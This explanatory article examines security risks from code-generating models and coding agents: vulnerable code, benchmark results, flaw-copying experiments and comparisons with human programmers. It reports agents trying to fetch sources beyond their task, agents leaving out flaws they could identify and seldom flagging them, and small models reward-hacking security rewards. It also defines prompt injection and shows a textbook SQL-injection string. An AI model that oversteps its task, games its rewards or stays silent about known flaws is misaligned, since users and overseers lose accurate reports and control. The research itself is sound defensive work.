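# Safety and security risks of code-generating AI models compared with risks from general AI

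## What code-generating models are and what they are compared with

A code-generating model is a language model that writes computer code. Some developers train a model specifically for this purpose, and others train one model for many kinds of work, including coding. Programmers use these models to finish lines of code, draft functions from English descriptions and, increasingly, complete whole jobs, which requires tools. A coding agent is a code-generating model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and carry out tasks over many steps.

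Writers on AI safety also worry about general AI, a possible system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work and can pursue goals on its own. Many call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Security researchers can observe and count most of the harms from coding models today, while the case for catastrophe from general AI rests on an argument about what a more capable system would do. The comparison needs some care because the models that write code in 2026 are largely the same ones that prompt the worry about general AI.

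### How a language model produces code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Initial training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. This also trains the model to predict dangerous coding habits that are common in that text. Later training can reward other things, such as writing code that passes tests.

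The first version of OpenAI's Codex is a simple example of the method. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, further trained OpenAI's GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. To generate a program, they gave Codex a function's name and a short description of what it should do, then sampled tokens until the model began on something else. They scored the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with about eight automatic tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general model from the same family, solved none.

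Chen and colleagues also measured what happens with more attempts. For each problem they drew n samples, counted the c samples that passed the tests, and estimated the chance that a random handful of k samples contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs exclude it, so pass@2 is one half. The reported score is the average over all problems.

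A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. When they used the tests to select a sample, it solved 77.5%. The 100 samples therefore often included a working program, but finding it meant running the candidates. Coding agents now do this themselves. But passing the tests only shows that a program does what the tests check, and a program can work correctly for honest users while still being open to attack.

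### A dentist's website

Suppose a dental practice has a website where patients download their invoices. The site takes a file name from the web address and sends back that file. The programmer forgot to check that the file is in the invoice folder, so a stranger who edits the address can fetch the staff password file.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. The edited address is an exploit, and so is a script that tries ten thousand such addresses.

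Two public lists track software flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaw, whatever program they occur in. The flaw in the dentist's invoice page is CWE-22, "path traversal". Researchers use these types to sort their results. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested agents on seven of them, including CWE-22. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) registers individual flaws in particular products. If the invoice page came in a software package that a thousand other practices run, the flaw can get its own CVE number, and each practice can look up whether its version has it. If the dentist's nephew wrote the page for this one site, the flaw will normally get no number, so a count of CVEs misses most flaws in private code.

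If attackers use the flaw before the maker of the package has a fix available, it is a zero-day.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Adding the missing check might take a skilled programmer ten minutes, for example, and finding every similar mistake in the package might take her a week. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs, which could be four minutes or all night.

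### From suggesting code to acting on live systems

Early Codex was useful within narrow limits. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) studied it for OpenAI in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* before rating its hazards. They found that it did best on tasks that fit inside a single function or module. It could handle two or three interdependent variables but did poorly with four or more, and it failed at programs whose parts run at the same time and must stay synchronized. Changing one word in the request often changed whether the answer was right.

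In 2021 GitHub previewed Copilot, a tool powered by Codex that suggested code as the programmer typed. At this stage the model only produced text. If Copilot suggested the dentist's invoice page without the check, the page could do no harm until a person accepted the code and put it online. The possible harm was the kind human programmers had always caused, except that one model could suggest the same mistake to a great many people.

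By 2024, code-generating models were available through chat windows as well as autocomplete, and extra software let some models run the code they wrote and show the result (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024, *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*). Chen and colleagues had recognized the danger of running generated code in their own laboratory in 2021. Because generated programs are often wrong and some public code is malicious, they ran every sample in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment from which a program could not alter the host machine or send data out.

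Today's agents routinely run commands. Sun and colleagues describe the usual setup, in which the agent has tools for reading and editing files and can run arbitrary commands, and the output of each command is added to the text from which the model computes its next step. The agent can search a repository, change a file, try to build the program, get an error message and change the file again.

This adds new kinds of harm, because a mistake now takes effect before anyone reviews it. A wrong command can wipe a folder on the programmer's machine. The agent also reads text written by strangers, which may contain a prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. How much damage an agent can do depends a good deal on how its access is restricted. Sun and colleagues had agents fill in missing code in real open-source projects, and in half of the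 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent tried to fetch the project's original source code. Every attempt failed because the agents ran in containers without network access, but many would presumably have worked on an ordinary laptop.

The last step is to give an agent the passwords or access keys for systems that customers are using. An agent told to tidy up the dentist's live database can then delete next month's appointments, or change a permission so that every patient's record is open to the internet. The dentist can restore the appointments from a backup, but can't retrieve records that strangers have already copied. Large companies have begun to use agents in daily operations. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that agents in the company's security centre sort tens of thousands of threat reports each month.

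Agents also work for longer without supervision. In *OpenAI's Rebranded Codex Promises to Work for Hours on Its Own*, Torres (2026) relayed OpenAI's description of a tool that can continue for "hours if needed". According to Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026), GitHub describes agents that run for days and coordinate with other agents. Both descriptions come from sellers and give little information about how often long runs succeed. During longer runs, people check the work less often, and more of it may depend on an early mistake.

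### General-purpose models and general AI

A general-purpose model is a present-day model trained for many kinds of task. General AI, by contrast, would have to perform at or above human level across most intellectual work and pursue goals on its own. GPT-3 was a general-purpose model, but it solved none of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, which shows that broad training does not make a model good at every task.

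The line between coding models and general-purpose models was never sharp. Khlaaf and colleagues limited their analysis to models specially trained on code, but added in a footnote that no "hard and fast distinction" separated these from models whose broader training data included some code. Codex itself was a general model with further training on code. Ji and colleagues point out that The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection for training general language models, includes 95 gigabytes from GitHub. In their 2024 report, they still divided the field into specialised models, such as Code Llama and DeepSeek Coder, and general-purpose ones, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude.

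By November 2026, the leading products can no longer be sorted this way. Copilot, which originally ran on Codex, now offers GPT-6.2 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot with smarter coding* lists scientific research, presentations and spreadsheets among that model's uses. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is used in both the company's chat site and its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI now uses the name Codex, which meant a model in 2021, for an agent that runs on general-purpose models.

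"Coding" therefore describes a job and a set of tools more than a kind of model. The distinction still matters because a model that can't delete anyone's database from a plain chat window could do so if given the right credentials. But a failure found in a coding agent is also a fact about a general-purpose model, not just a quirk of a narrow programming tool. The comparison with general AI is between what current models do in one line of work and what a possible successor might do in nearly all of them. It is debatable how much we can learn about such a successor from current models.

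### How much code the models write

Pichai said in April 2026 that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google sells AI models, and Pichai did not explain how the company calculates the share. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns that the figure covers only one company. It compares the figure with a survey by the firm Sonar, in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

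The best figures for the profession as a whole come from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which reports a survey of more than 15,000 developers between May and July 2026. In the survey, 68% used coding agents at work every day and 90% at least once a week. Claude Code was the most common tool, at 39%. JetBrains sells coding tools, but it reweighted the sample so that its own customers would not dominate.

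Even developers who use agents daily still write some of their code themselves. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same developers estimated that in the previous month agents had fully written about 47% of their code, about 38% was their own work with some AI help, and 27% was entirely their own. (The shares add up to more than 100% because people picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Only about 22% of developers relied on agents for more than 80% of their code.

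GitHub's own records also support this. In September 2026, coding agents opened 110 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project that someone can review before they are added (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That was over 40% of all pull requests, up from 17% in March. GitHub sells Copilot, so it may benefit from reporting high agent use, and a proposed change is not yet working software. But the number of pull requests that projects accepted also rose, from 538 million to 1.3 billion in a year.

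All this strains review, the main safeguard that "approved by engineers" refers to. Sun and colleagues write that developers check a falling share of what agents produce. Yet 58% of developers told JetBrains they have to spend more time reviewing AI output, according to IT之家 (2026), in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*. Both can be true if the amount of code has grown faster than the time people spend checking it.

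### Five risks and one question

In 2024 Ji and colleagues sorted the dangers into three groups: models write insecure code, attackers can manipulate the models, and insecure output finds its way into the training data of later models. Since then agents have gained tools and the models have become much more capable, so the list now needs five entries:

1. Models write software with vulnerabilities in it.
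2. Attackers get at programmers and companies through the coding tools they use.
3. People use the models to carry out cyberattacks.
4. Coding models speed up the development of AI itself, since AI developers use them too.
5. Agents do things that go beyond what their users told them to do.

The first three would be problems even if nobody ever built general AI, and security engineers have dealt with versions of them for decades. The fourth could bring general AI closer and leave less time to prepare for it. The fifth may be an early and mostly harmless form of the behaviour on which the argument for catastrophe depends, or it may be ordinary software failure that better permissions and testing will fix. How much the risks of coding models overlap with the risk from general AI depends on which of these readings the evidence supports.

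## Why models write vulnerable code

A code-generating model can write vulnerable software for several reasons. Its training text contains flawed code, and later training often rewards programs for working, whether or not they are safe. Users often leave security out of their requests. When a model adds to an existing project, it tends to copy the project's existing practices, including its mistakes. Researchers have tested this copying in controlled experiments, but much of the evidence for the other causes is indirect.

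### One query, written two ways

Suppose the dentist's website lets the receptionist look up appointments by surname. The site has to turn what she types into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. The simplest way is to paste the surname into the middle of the command:

```
db.execute("SELECT date, time FROM appointments WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")
```

If she types Okafor, the database returns Mr Okafor's appointments. But suppose somebody types `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after the x ends the surname early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command:

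```
SELECT date, time FROM appointments WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

One always equals one, so the database returns every appointment in the practice. This flaw is SQL injection, or CWE-89. The safe version looks almost the same:

```
db.execute("SELECT date, time FROM appointments WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder in what programmers call a prepared statement. The database receives the command and the surname separately, so it treats any text entered as a surname to search for, even if that text contains a command.

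Both versions pass a test that looks up Okafor. A test that looked up O'Brien would break the first version because of the apostrophe, but the tester would have to think of trying such a name.

### Habits from public code

A model learns to predict its training text, so it is likely to repeat mistakes that many programmers make. Chen and colleagues described this in 2021 as picking up "bad habits". They had Codex models of several sizes generate about 30,000 samples of code that sets up encryption. They counted a sample as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or the AES cipher in ECB mode, which leaves patterns visible because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. Models of all sizes often chose these settings, and the larger ones were not clearly better.

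*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) gives a similar AES example and calls the quality of training data the root cause. That is plausible, but the example only shows that models make the same mistakes found in public code. To show that public code causes these mistakes, someone would have to train the same model with and without that code.

C programs often work out how much memory to reserve by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. If the result is too large for the computer to store, it wraps round to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks a check for this. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that the models it tested left out the check too, and that explicit instructions to guard against the problem had no measurable effect on tasks involving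 this calculation.

Models don't always reproduce the common mistakes in their training text, though. In 2026, the security firm Theori used Xint, a code scanner it sells, to test 28 applications that AI models had written or rewritten. According to Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, the researchers expected many injection flaws because so much public code has them. In the 27 small applications, injection accounted for only 3 of 196 findings. The models used prepared statements without being asked.

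Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, says in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that this is because models better understand well-documented flaws, and because those flaws tend to be simple ones that take little context to spot and fix.

Models still had other bad habits, such as leaving default secret keys in their code. Web applications use a secret key to sign the token that proves who is logged in, and the sample code that comes with web frameworks often includes a default key. Anyone who knows the default can forge a login. Exposed secrets of this kind made up 11 of the 23 critical findings in the small applications. Xint hypothesizes that models copy the defaults from quick-start examples and that nobody notices because the application runs just as well with them.

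### Rewards for code that works

After initial training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs, a testing system runs them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. If the tests only look up names like Okafor, both versions of the query earn the same reward, so this stage doesn't favour the safe one. A safety check that sometimes rejects a legitimate input could even reduce the model's reward.

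Coding agents produce working code much more often than secure code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks with separate tests for function and security. The OpenCode agent, running GPT-5.4, met the functional standard on 93.0% of the tasks and the security standard on 28.5%. Training that rewarded function alone would likely produce a gap like this, but security may also be harder to get right, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

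### What the request leaves out

For some of the small applications, Theori's researchers gave the models casual requests like "make me a simple board" and said nothing about security. Across all 28 applications, the most common flaw was a missing limit on how much work a stranger can make the server do, which accounted for 93 of 434 findings. A message board might try to load every message when someone opens the page. Wesie told Help Net Security that preventing this requires knowing how many requests the service should handle, and that this number often isn't in the code. When the user doesn't mention it either, the model can't look it up.

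In other cases the model can write more secure code but doesn't do so unprompted. Sun and colleagues, the ETH Zurich group, asked three agents to write web applications from detailed specifications. When they added one sentence telling the agents to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, all three wrote substantially more secure programs. That sentence contained no technical information, so the agents must already have been able to write more secure code.

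Some chatbots save a user's preferences, including insecure coding habits, and apply them to later conversations. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports tests of ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok with such habits among the saved preferences. Average vulnerability rates rose by between 2.7 and 50.3 percentage points. In one example, ChatGPT switched to SHA-1, a method of fingerprinting data that is obsolete for security purposes. In most settings the programs passed more of their functional tests than before, so a user who checked only whether the code worked would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

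### Copying the code next door

In 2021, Chen and colleagues directly tested whether Codex imitates bugs in its prompt. They wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error, for each of 30 HumanEval problems. Then they had Codex attempt 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The examples were correct in one condition and buggy in the other. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little.

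Codex had only learned to predict text, and a file with three bugs probably has a fourth. A larger model is presumably better at picking up on this, which would explain why it suffers more from bad examples. Chen and colleagues called the result misalignment, meaning a difference between what an AI system does or aims at and what its users intended. They used the term because Codex could write better code and did so after better examples.

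"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (2021) predicted that Codex would continue insecure code with insecure code, just as it had continued buggy code with buggy code. But the bugs in that experiment were ordinary errors, and the encryption test found no clear trend with model size, so the 2021 result doesn't establish that larger models copy more vulnerabilities. Current models have also had much more training in following instructions than Codex had.

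A later experiment in *SoK* (2025) found no such copying. Researchers showed models either the vulnerable or the repaired version of 200 functions, covering 75 types of flaw. Models that saw the repaired version reproduced the flaw just as often as those that saw the vulnerable one, and the paper concluded that modern models resist copying from a single example. This may not hold for coding agents, which read many files and pick their own examples.

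Sun and colleagues studied agents of this kind using two sets of tasks in which only the security of the surrounding code changed. The first set had 96 tasks, made up of 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks. The agent had to write the backend, the part of the application that runs on the server. The project folder was either empty or held up to five finished applications that the new one didn't depend on. These existing applications were either all secure or all insecure, and each shared at least one possible type of flaw with the new application. The researchers then attacked the backend the agent had written.

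The other set had 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers cut out code where a memory flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary check in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other.

Their measure is the share of programs that both work and resist attack:

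pass_sec(C) = E_t E_y [ ∏_{v ∈ V(t)} pass_t(y) × sec_{t,v}(y) ]

Here C is the surrounding code, t is a task, and y is a program the agent wrote for that task. V(t) is the set of flaw types that could occur in the task. The term pass is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't, and sec is 1 if the tests find no flaw of type v. ∏ multiplies the results for all the types, and the E terms average over the tasks and over repeated attempts.

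An invoice page that works and blocks path traversal but allows SQL injection would score (1 × 1) × (1 × 0) = 0, the same as a page that never loads. The tests can miss flaws, so the true share of secure programs may be lower than the score. The standard for the C and C++ tasks was looser, requiring only that the project build and that one known attack fail.

In the C and C++ tasks, the average score across five agents was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The drops ranged from 25 to 49 points, and the largest was for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%. In one task from OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, GPT-5.6 Sol read a similar file and copied its bounds check when there was one, but left the check out when there wasn't.

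The effect in backend work was much smaller. Insecure neighbours lowered the average score of three agents by 3.4 points compared with an empty folder, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The resulting 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is the figure to compare with 35.4. Sun and colleagues think the effects differ because an agent has to read the surrounding code to fill a gap in a C project, while it can write a new web application without looking at the neighbouring ones.

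The copying was also fairly specific. Neighbouring code with flaws that couldn't occur in the new application made little consistent difference, so insecure code nearby doesn't seem to make an agent careless in general.

The 35.4-point gap is not an estimate of the effect in a typical project. The researchers chose places where similar code existed and edited that code to be all secure or all insecure, while real projects usually contain a mixture. The C and C++ tasks also had no neutral version, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from insecure examples doing harm and how much from secure ones helping.

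### Recognising a flaw after writing it

Sun and colleagues then took C and C++ programs in which three of the agents had reproduced the flaw, and questioned each agent about its own code in two separate copies of the conversation. When asked whether the program contained any bugs, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, ranging from 64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another piece of code, and that code had a similar flaw.

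The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless someone asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it at the end of 11.8% of its vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 at the end of 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

In most of these cases, the agent could find the flaw when it was looking for flaws, but it didn't apply that knowledge while writing code, when it had a ready-made pattern to copy. Human programmers also find mistakes on rereading that they missed while typing. A model's skill at finding vulnerabilities is therefore a poor guide to how safely it writes code.

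The answers have some limits as evidence. Asking whether a program has any bugs hints that it does. The researchers also asked only about programs that had the flaw, so the 69.9% doesn't measure how often an agent would have reported a flaw in a sound program. And a model's account of why it did something may not describe what produced the code, though here the account is more believable than usual because changing only the neighbouring code changed the result.

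Sun and colleagues call this a misalignment between knowledge and behaviour. Programmers usually want new code to match the project, and the agents gave this reasonable goal too much weight when it conflicted with security, so the misalignment doesn't require a hidden aim.

### From single lines to system-wide rules

The SQL flaw is in one line, and changing that line fixes it. Access control, the rules about who may see or change what, is harder to get right. Suppose the dental practice grows into a chain of forty clinics, and each manager may edit only her own clinic's rota. Every page that can change a rota has to check which clinic it belongs to. If three hundred pages do this correctly and one doesn't, any manager can use that page to edit any rota. The faulty page may look fine on its own, because the rule it breaks is written elsewhere or not written down at all.

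Theori's results suggest that models have more trouble with access control as software grows. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote 27 small applications, and access-control flaws made up 22 of the 196 findings (11%) in them. The share was 66 of 238 (28%) in Gnuboard7, a large message-board application that AI had rewritten from an older version to make it more secure. The small applications usually stopped users from editing each other's posts, but in Gnuboard7 a user in charge of one board could edit another board.

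This is suggestive at best, since the 28% comes from a single application that was also a rewrite of old software, so size was not the only difference. Injection accounted for 41 of that application's 238 findings, so the encouraging result on prepared statements may apply mainly to small programs. It is also unclear how well Theori checked the findings, because Xint's description of the method calls all 434 proven exploitable, while its list of caveats says they are "not exploit-proven". Leano (2026) introduced the study in *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* by saying that most organizations know "AI generates code with more security flaws and bugs". The study can't support that comparison because Theori scanned no human-written applications.

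Still, the pattern fits Wesie's explanation. It matters for review because someone who checks an agent's changes line by line can catch a pasted-together query, but will easily miss the one page out of three hundred that doesn't apply a rule.

### Prompts, reasoning and self-review

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. *Broken by Default*, which covered mostly older models, found that a security prompt improved results by only 4 percentage points on average and dismissed the gain as noise. The newer agents in the ETH Zurich study responded much better, but they still copied insecure surrounding code. With the security prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on the C and C++ tasks when the surrounding code was secure and 68% when it was insecure.

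Sun and colleagues also warned the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code. This narrowed the gap for all five agents in C and C++, but it didn't change GPT-5.6 Sol's losses from insecure neighbours in the backend tasks. The agents also benefited less from secure neighbours with the warning than with an instruction to follow the project's style, so they seem to have relied less on existing code of any kind. The style instruction, which many programmers would consider good practice, made things worse in insecure projects, raising the loss for the Chinese model GLM 5.3 in backend work from 4.5 to 9 points.

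Many current models can also reason, meaning they generate intermediate text to work through a problem before answering. All the agents in the ETH Zurich study reasoned, at settings from medium to maximum, and all of them copied flaws, so reasoning is not enough to prevent copying. It may still help, but the study had no runs without reasoning for comparison.

Self-review looks more promising because agents recognise most of their flaws when asked, but it can also raise many false alarms. In *Broken by Default*, older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 70 of their 89 flaws. When Le and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge source code, it flagged 72% of the insecure cases and 50% of the secure ones.

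They then tested whether such feedback improves programs. GPT-5.4 mini wrote solutions to security-critical tasks and revised them over five rounds, using one of several kinds of feedback. Hidden tests measured function and security together. When the feedback came from an AI judge that read the code, the share of programs the judge considered secure rose by 16 points, but the score on the hidden tests didn't rise. Feedback from static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, raised the hidden-test score by 6.7 points.

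Le and colleagues' own system, FALCON, did best, with a gain of 25.2 points, from 61.3% to 86.6%. It has one model write attacks, runs them against the program, and checks what happened. For the appointment search, it would enter the trick surname and see whether the whole list came back. Checking the result of one attack is easier than judging whether a page of code is safe against every possible input, and a successful attack gives the coding model a concrete failure to fix.

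The gains were much smaller when agents had to change whole projects. On SusVibes, FALCON raised the share of tasks that met the security standard by 3 to 5 percentage points, and even the best model reached only about 25%. An attack-based check can only find flaws that are exposed by the attacks the model generates.

### Training on secure code

Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 that developers remove insecure code from the training data, or label the data by quality and then ask the model for high-quality code. They thought the selection would probably need automatic tools, because people find it hard to write flawless code. Developers can also reward the model for secure code during later training, which researchers have tested more directly.

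A security reward is easy to satisfy in useless ways. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) points out that an empty program would always count as safe, so its authors also reward the model for keeping the length and structure of its original answer. Le and colleagues gave equal weight to function and security:

r = 0.5 × r_func + 0.5 × r_sec

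Here r_func is the share of functional tests that the program passes, and r_sec is the security score. The researchers trained two small versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, using different sources for the security score. With the larger version, 57.1% of programs passed hidden tests of both function and security when a static analyser supplied the score, and 54.5% passed when a model trained to score code supplied it. The share rose to 68.7% with FALCON and 77.3% with FALCON and the scoring model combined.

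When the smaller version was trained with either the analyser or the scoring model alone, its performance on the hidden tests eventually fell even as its reward kept rising. This looks like reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Both versions are tiny by current standards, and larger models may behave differently. But the result is a reason for caution when a developer reports that a model has improved on the same security measure it was trained on.

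Cleaner training data also wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from copying flaws, because the flaws are already in the user's project. Sun and colleagues recommend that developers train models on many tasks where the existing code is vulnerable, so that the models learn when not to follow it. They worry that each copied flaw will become an example for the next agent and that projects will get steadily less secure. Their experiments covered only one round of changes, so they didn't test this prediction.

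The same tendency can help a programmer who fixes existing flaws before giving an agent new work. When the neighbouring code was secure and GPT-5.6 Sol had no instructions about security, it scored 9 points higher on the backend tasks than it did in an empty folder.

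## How much vulnerable code reaches software in use

Nobody has directly counted the vulnerable AI-written code in the software people use. Researchers have estimated parts of it by testing models in the lab, comparing their code with human code, scanning public projects and tracing known flaws back to the tools that wrote them. The flaw rates they report include 12% of files, 40% of programs written for risky tasks and 91% of whole applications. These rates are shares of different things, so they don't contradict each other.

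### Scanning code and attacking it

Static analysis searches code for patterns that often lead to security flaws. A scanner would probably flag the dentist's appointment search, where the program pastes a surname into a database command. Because the scanner never runs the program, researchers can use it on hundreds of thousands of fragments. But it may flag the search even when an earlier step only lets through surnames from a fixed list, so that no attack could work. Because the scanner has no information about the clinics' rules, it will usually miss the page that lets a manager edit another clinic's rota.

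The alternative is to run the program and attack it, as FALCON does. A successful attack shows that the flaw is real, but when one attack fails, another might still work. Testing this way requires a complete program and someone to write attacks for each task, so the tests usually cover at most a few hundred tasks.

Asking an AI model to look for flaws is relatively easy, but the results can be hard to interpret. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had three chatbots write nine office scripts, then told Claude Code to list at most five security problems in each. It listed 45, the maximum possible, and might well have listed more if the limit had been ten per script. Kahn and Hastings concluded that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities, but they didn't attack any of the scripts, and their combined list of problems includes "dead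 code", meaning code that never runs.

### Laboratory failure rates

The best-known early figure comes from Pearce and colleagues, who tested GitHub Copilot in 2021 in situations where a programmer could easily introduce a known type of flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable. *VibeGuard* (2026) rightly limits this figure to "security-sensitive scenarios". The rate for everyday code should be lower, since a program that sorts a list of names, for example, has no database command to inject anything into.

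Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has published a series of tests of newer models. In its 2026 results, the models wrote secure code for 56% of tasks on average. *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a TechRadar article by a Veracode executive, gives a figure of about 55% and reports no significant difference between small and large models. OpenAI's GPT-5 models with reasoning scored 70% or more, while a GPT-5 version without reasoning scored 52%. This suggests that reasoning helps, although the versions may differ in other ways.

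The article's figures for individual languages are less reliable. It gives pass rates below 30% for Java and between 38% and 45% for Python, C# and JavaScript, which can't average 55% if those languages make up most of the test. The figures for Python, C# and JavaScript are probably failure rates. Veracode has since published an update. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in late October that Claude and GPT-6 led the ranking and that progress was slow.

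Newer models aren't always safer. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 Python tasks built around dangerous types of flaw, ran the full set 20 times per model, and checked the code with two static analysers. For Opus 4.8, 54.4% of first drafts were clean. The rate was 46.9% for Sonnet 4.6 but 34.8% for its successor, Sonnet 5, slightly above the 30.6% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

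Tests that attack the programs also find high failure rates. In BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications, researchers could exploit about half of the programs that otherwise worked. Newer agents are much better at producing working code, but much of it is still insecure. Based on the gap between function and security in Le and colleagues' SusVibes results, the agent running GPT-5.4 wrote code that worked but was insecure on at least 64.5% of the tasks. Such code is the most likely to reach customers because it passes the checks an ordinary user would make.

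GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the ETH Zurich group's C and C++ tasks when it had secure surrounding code and a security prompt, but each of those tasks tested only one attack. A benchmark's failure rate depends heavily on how risky its tasks are and how many attacks the researchers try, so none of these numbers is the failure rate for code in general.

### The human baseline

Most benchmarks don't include results from human programmers, so they can't show whether AI code is worse than the code it replaces. For example, a 45% failure rate for AI would be an improvement if human programmers failed 60% of the same tasks.

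Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023) made an early comparison in *Is GitHub's Copilot as bad as humans at introducing vulnerabilities in code?* They collected places in C and C++ projects where a person had introduced a vulnerability, gave Copilot the code leading up to each one, and had it continue. Copilot reproduced the flaw about 33% of the time and wrote the repaired version about 25% of the time. The comparison favors Copilot because the study included only cases where a person had made the mistake, which set the human failure rate at 100%.

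The largest matched comparison is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, September 2026). The researchers took human-written functions from about 34,000 public repositories and had three models write each function again from its description. They scanned the resulting 787,562 pairs across three programming languages with Semgrep, a static analyser. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding.

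| Language | Human programmers | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and the small open model gpt-oss-20B for C. These models are all old or weak by current standards, so the table is mostly of historical interest.

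The models wrote more vulnerable functions than people did in Java, but the results in Python are less clear. According to the paper's summary, models produced 1.4 to 6.5 times as many vulnerable functions as people in these two languages, yet its own counts put Qwen in Python at only 1.03 times the human figure. In C, the human code had more of the most serious findings, with 13,565 against 5,941 for gpt-oss-20B. Much of this difference came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it reserved. About 16% of Qwen's answers in C were empty or too malformed for Semgrep to read, which partly explains its low rate in that language.

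The comparison also depends on whether flagged functions are counted as a share of all functions or per line of code. The AI-written functions were roughly half as long as the human ones, so a model with the same share of flagged functions as people would have about twice as many flagged functions per thousand lines.

The comparison also slightly favors the human functions, which came from published projects where other programmers may have corrected them over several years. The models had one attempt, with only a short description and no access to the rest of the project. But the models' training data may have included many of the original functions, which would make their code more like the human code and hide some of the difference.

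Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the tasks. Semgrep found at least one problem in 30.2% of Claude's answers and 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C, and small enough to be chance in Java. Serious findings were significantly more common only in Python, where they appeared in 7.5% of Claude's answers and 1.5% of the human ones. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, so length explains little of the difference in those languages.

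These 600 tasks came from a collection of cases in which at least two of the older models had made similar mistakes, whether or not the human programmers had made them too. If models share bad habits, as the results suggest, this selection makes Claude look worse compared with people than it would on ordinary tasks, so the 7.5-point gap is probably larger than the gap in everyday code.

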